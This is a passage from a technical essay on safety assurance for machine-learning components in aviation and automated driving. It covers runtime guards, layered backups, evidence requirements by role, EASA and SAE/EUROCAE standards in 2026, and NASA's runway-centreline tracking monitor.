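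The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, seeks assurance of the network itself. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes what this involves for networks that stay fixed after training. Developers have to show that the data are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and that the network performs well on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. They also have to show that it still performs as required once converted into the software that runs on the aircraft. Agogino and colleagues wrote the report at NASA to inform the US aviation regulator. They leave open how much of this evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk, and a supporter of guards would press them on that.

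Trust in the network is easiest to justify when the correct output is known for every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems, each specified by a large table of situations and correct advisories. The table for a real system would take more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables, compared the outputs with every entry, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The best designs got at least 97% of entries right and, with the stored corrections, gave the right answer for every situation in the tables. This made the horizontal system almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical system more than ten times smaller.

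A reachability predictor could have the same protection if its state has few variables. With three variables and 100 values of each, the grid has a million points. A reachability checker that takes 0.9 seconds per point would label them all in about ten days. With six variables, labeling the grid would take more than 28,000 years on one computer. Comparing the predictor with the checker at grid points also proves nothing about the states between them. Christensen and colleagues note that an earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover whole regions of the state space, although only for a restricted set of speeds and times.

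Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two views as ends of a spectrum and accept that both have merit when engineers apply them well. In practice, the views differ in how much the case relies on the network. Some reliance is reasonable if an oracle can give the correct output for every state. There is no such oracle for a network that reads camera images, so the argument for guards is much stronger.

### When the guard needs machine learning too

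However, guards also need information about their surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby divide this information into a local model, which records where things are now, and a domain model, which describes how they move. Engineers can write the domain model for a car explicitly from the physics of braking and tyre friction. The local model has to come from sensor data, and in ordinary traffic, recognising other road users in that data usually requires machine learning. If a pedestrian is missing from the local model, the guard will not brake for them, even if its rules are perfect.

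The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 illustrates this. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other", as the classifications from its sensor systems changed and the software switched between those systems, so it never established a path for her. A guard that used the same local model would have had no reliable prediction of where she was going.

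Guards without machine learning avoid this weakness but can be crude. Automatic emergency braking responds to obstacles ahead, but a study of accidents involving human drivers sorted them into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect on sideways collisions at intersections. They consider the counterargument that a last-second guard may not need to recognise every cause of an accident, since it can do little except brake or swerve. The guard would still have to detect the danger and choose correctly between the two.

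A neural safety monitor is a guard that depends on machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby's proposals for improving the situation with such guards also apply to where to put the monitor and what to put around it.

### Simpler conditions, layered guards and explicit world models

The simplest solution is to change the task. A conventional navigation system can guard an uncrewed aircraft that only has to stay inside a fixed volume of air. A shuttle bus on a fenced track does not have to distinguish cyclists from parked cars. The factory shuttle could run on such a track, which would remove most of the doubts about perception from its case.

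Where that is impossible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station. The control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a separate shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard of assurance. The limitation system is still useful because it makes emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, less frequent. In a car, a neural monitor could serve as the limitation system, with conventional emergency braking as the backup. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements and consider four of them strongly assurable, all of which include a conventionally engineered backup.

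The failure rate allowed for the backup depends heavily on whether the case takes credit for the neural layer. If the layer averts 99% of hazards in the shuttle example, only one hazard per 1,000 hours reaches the backup. A case that counts this reduction requires the backup to fail on no more than one in 100 of the hazards that reach it. But the neural layer missed those hazards, and they may be difficult for the backup too. If the case takes no credit for the layer, the backup must fail on no more than one in 10,000 hazards. Emergency braking would not meet that requirement if even a small share of the hazards came from the side.

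The layers should also have separate local models, so that they are less likely to miss the same object. The controller has to identify each object and predict where it may go next, but a safety layer might only need to detect an object and keep clear of it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A safety layer that detects only an obstruction could change lanes before the emergency system brakes hard. But two local models will often disagree, and each disagreement can cause a false alarm.

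An alternative is to maintain one explicit world model and use it to predict the next sensor readings. The system makes small corrections to the model when the readings differ slightly from the prediction, and runs a slower, more careful analysis when they differ a lot. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been following suddenly disappears from the sensor data, another vehicle may be hiding it, such as a white truck against bright clouds. The car can add the suspected truck to the model and change lanes as a precaution. Prediction errors also allow the system to check perception continuously without labels. But if the system compares lists of detected objects instead of raw sensor data, an object that it never detects will not cause a prediction error. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for this design and would still add a conventional backup.

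They also suggest having several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a motorway might need cameras that look further ahead, image processing without machine learning, and a lower speed. A separate detector would choose the backup, so it would have to recognise the conditions reliably.

### Evidence for different roles

How much evidence a neural monitor needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. In the shuttle example, the monitor could advise a human driver, serve as one layer in front of a conventional backup, or be the only protection. The table's detection rates for the first two roles are illustrative, and its hours assume one hazard every ten hours.

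| Role | Hazards it must detect | Hazards without a miss (95% confidence) | Hours of operation | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory warning | 90% | 29 | 290 | How drivers respond to warnings and to their absence |
| One layer among several | 99% | 299 | 2,990 | That it cannot delay or block the backup, and which errors the two share |
| Sole protection | 99.99% | 30,000 | 300,000 | Every sub-claim in the case above |

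An advisory monitor can make driving less safe if drivers come to rely on it, even though they remain responsible. Suppose that an attentive driver misses 1 hazard in 10,000. Given a monitor that detects 90% of hazards, the driver relaxes and misses 1 in 100 on their own. Even if the driver responds to every warning, and driver and monitor make independent errors, both now miss 1 hazard in 1,000, ten times as many as the driver missed before. The evidence for an advisory monitor therefore has to include trials with real users that last long enough for their habits to change.

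In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly states that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. A software tool may need no qualification if somebody independently verifies all its outputs. EASA adds that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that including a human in the process is not enough.

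Early applications in aviation are in less demanding roles. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names systems that warn of a runway overrun as the likely first candidates, followed by traffic detection. Design assurance levels run from E to A, and A applies where a failure could be catastrophic. Christensen and colleagues report that conventional methods have been compatible with machine learning up to level C for some applications, including recognizing runway signs, but they consider these methods insufficient above that level. A neural monitor that is an airliner's only protection against a catastrophe would need level A.

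### Rules and standards at the end of 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed guidance on machine learning, but the rules based on it are still proposals. The guidance uses three levels for AI that takes part in decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. A monitor that only warns a pilot would be at Level 1, and one that switches to a fallback by itself would be at Level 2 or 3. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed third issue, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

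In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, with other techniques to follow. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period ended in March and that, as of September, EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation.

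The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing it to cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. Their slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) listed June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

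ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is already in force, allows developers to meet safety requirements for a complex function by monitoring it at run time instead of assuring its design. This helps with a neural controller but much less with a neural monitor, because the standard requires design assurance for the run-time assurance components, including the monitor. A developer could instead treat the neural predictor as another unassured function and put a conventional monitor around it, which is the layered arrangement that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

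ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles and includes guidance on their assurance argument. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, starts from the assurance case and, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators.

*Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that applies across industries. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements as well as guidance. ISO and IEC registered the project for its first part in May 2024. Its scope distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using conventional technology to keep an AI system safe. A neural safety monitor belongs to the first category, even when the controller it monitors also uses AI.

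### NASA's runway-centreline tracker

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, shows how developers can gather evidence that a system meets EASA's objectives. The system steers an uncrewed aircraft along a runway. A deep network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller uses these estimates to steer. The safety monitor is conventional software that watches the network, but an assessor would need much of the same evidence for a neural predictor used in a monitor.

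The hazard is easy to trace. For a similar system, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how obscured runway markings or a controller malfunction can take the aircraft too far from the centreline, after which it may leave the side of the runway. The network is much harder to analyse. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) uses one for autonomous taxiing that has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

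He and Schumann list 19 relevant objectives from EASA's first guidance, published in 2021. One requires developers to record the operating conditions that determined their choice of training data. He and Schumann saw why this matters when they ran the system in a flight simulator at different times of day. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 AM. It worked satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its performance dropped after 2 PM, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway. He and Schumann therefore added a rule that the system may operate only between 9 AM and 2:30 PM.

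The rule turns a test result into an operating limit that a conventional monitor can enforce. However, it allows operation for half an hour after the time when He and Schumann say performance drops. Clock time is also only a substitute for the shadow's position, which depends on the season and the runway's direction. An assessor would want either a limit on the sun's position or tests on other dates and runways.

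To find such limits, He and Schumann use a statistical model that chooses new simulations close to the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This saves a lot of time, because each run takes about three minutes and 30,000 runs would take two months on one simulator. But the chosen runs are not a random sample of normal use, so their failure rate does not estimate the failure rate in service. Another EASA objective requires quantifiable guarantees of how well the network generalises to new inputs. He and Schumann report success rates under various conditions but no such guarantee.

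In a comparison of two networks on images taken with a patch of dirt on the lens, the first performed better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain positions. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to the dirt. The monitor can therefore switch from the first network to the second when it detects dirt in a critical position, and to a conventional fallback if neither network is suitable. This addresses EASA's objectives on reducing the remaining risk.

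Other rules check the aircraft's movement. For example, the aircraft must not spend more than ten seconds near the right edge of the runway while pointing further to the right. The interval prevents brief errors from causing false alarms, but it may be too long. At 25 knots, the taxiing speed in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, an aircraft pointing five degrees off course moves about 11 metres sideways in ten seconds. The case would have to show that the runway is wide enough for this sideways movement and for the fallback's correction.

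This rule also takes the distance and heading from the network it is supposed to check. If a network made the aircraft follow an imaginary centreline, as in the taxiing tests by Sharifi and colleagues, it would output a small distance and a correct heading, and the rule would raise no alarm. An independent position measurement could reveal the error. He and Schumann's monitor receives navigation data, for example from GPS, but uses them only for the starting position and the speed along the runway. He and Schumann also do not treat these measurements as verified. If this check relied on GPS, the case would also need a sub-claim about the receiver's accuracy on that runway.
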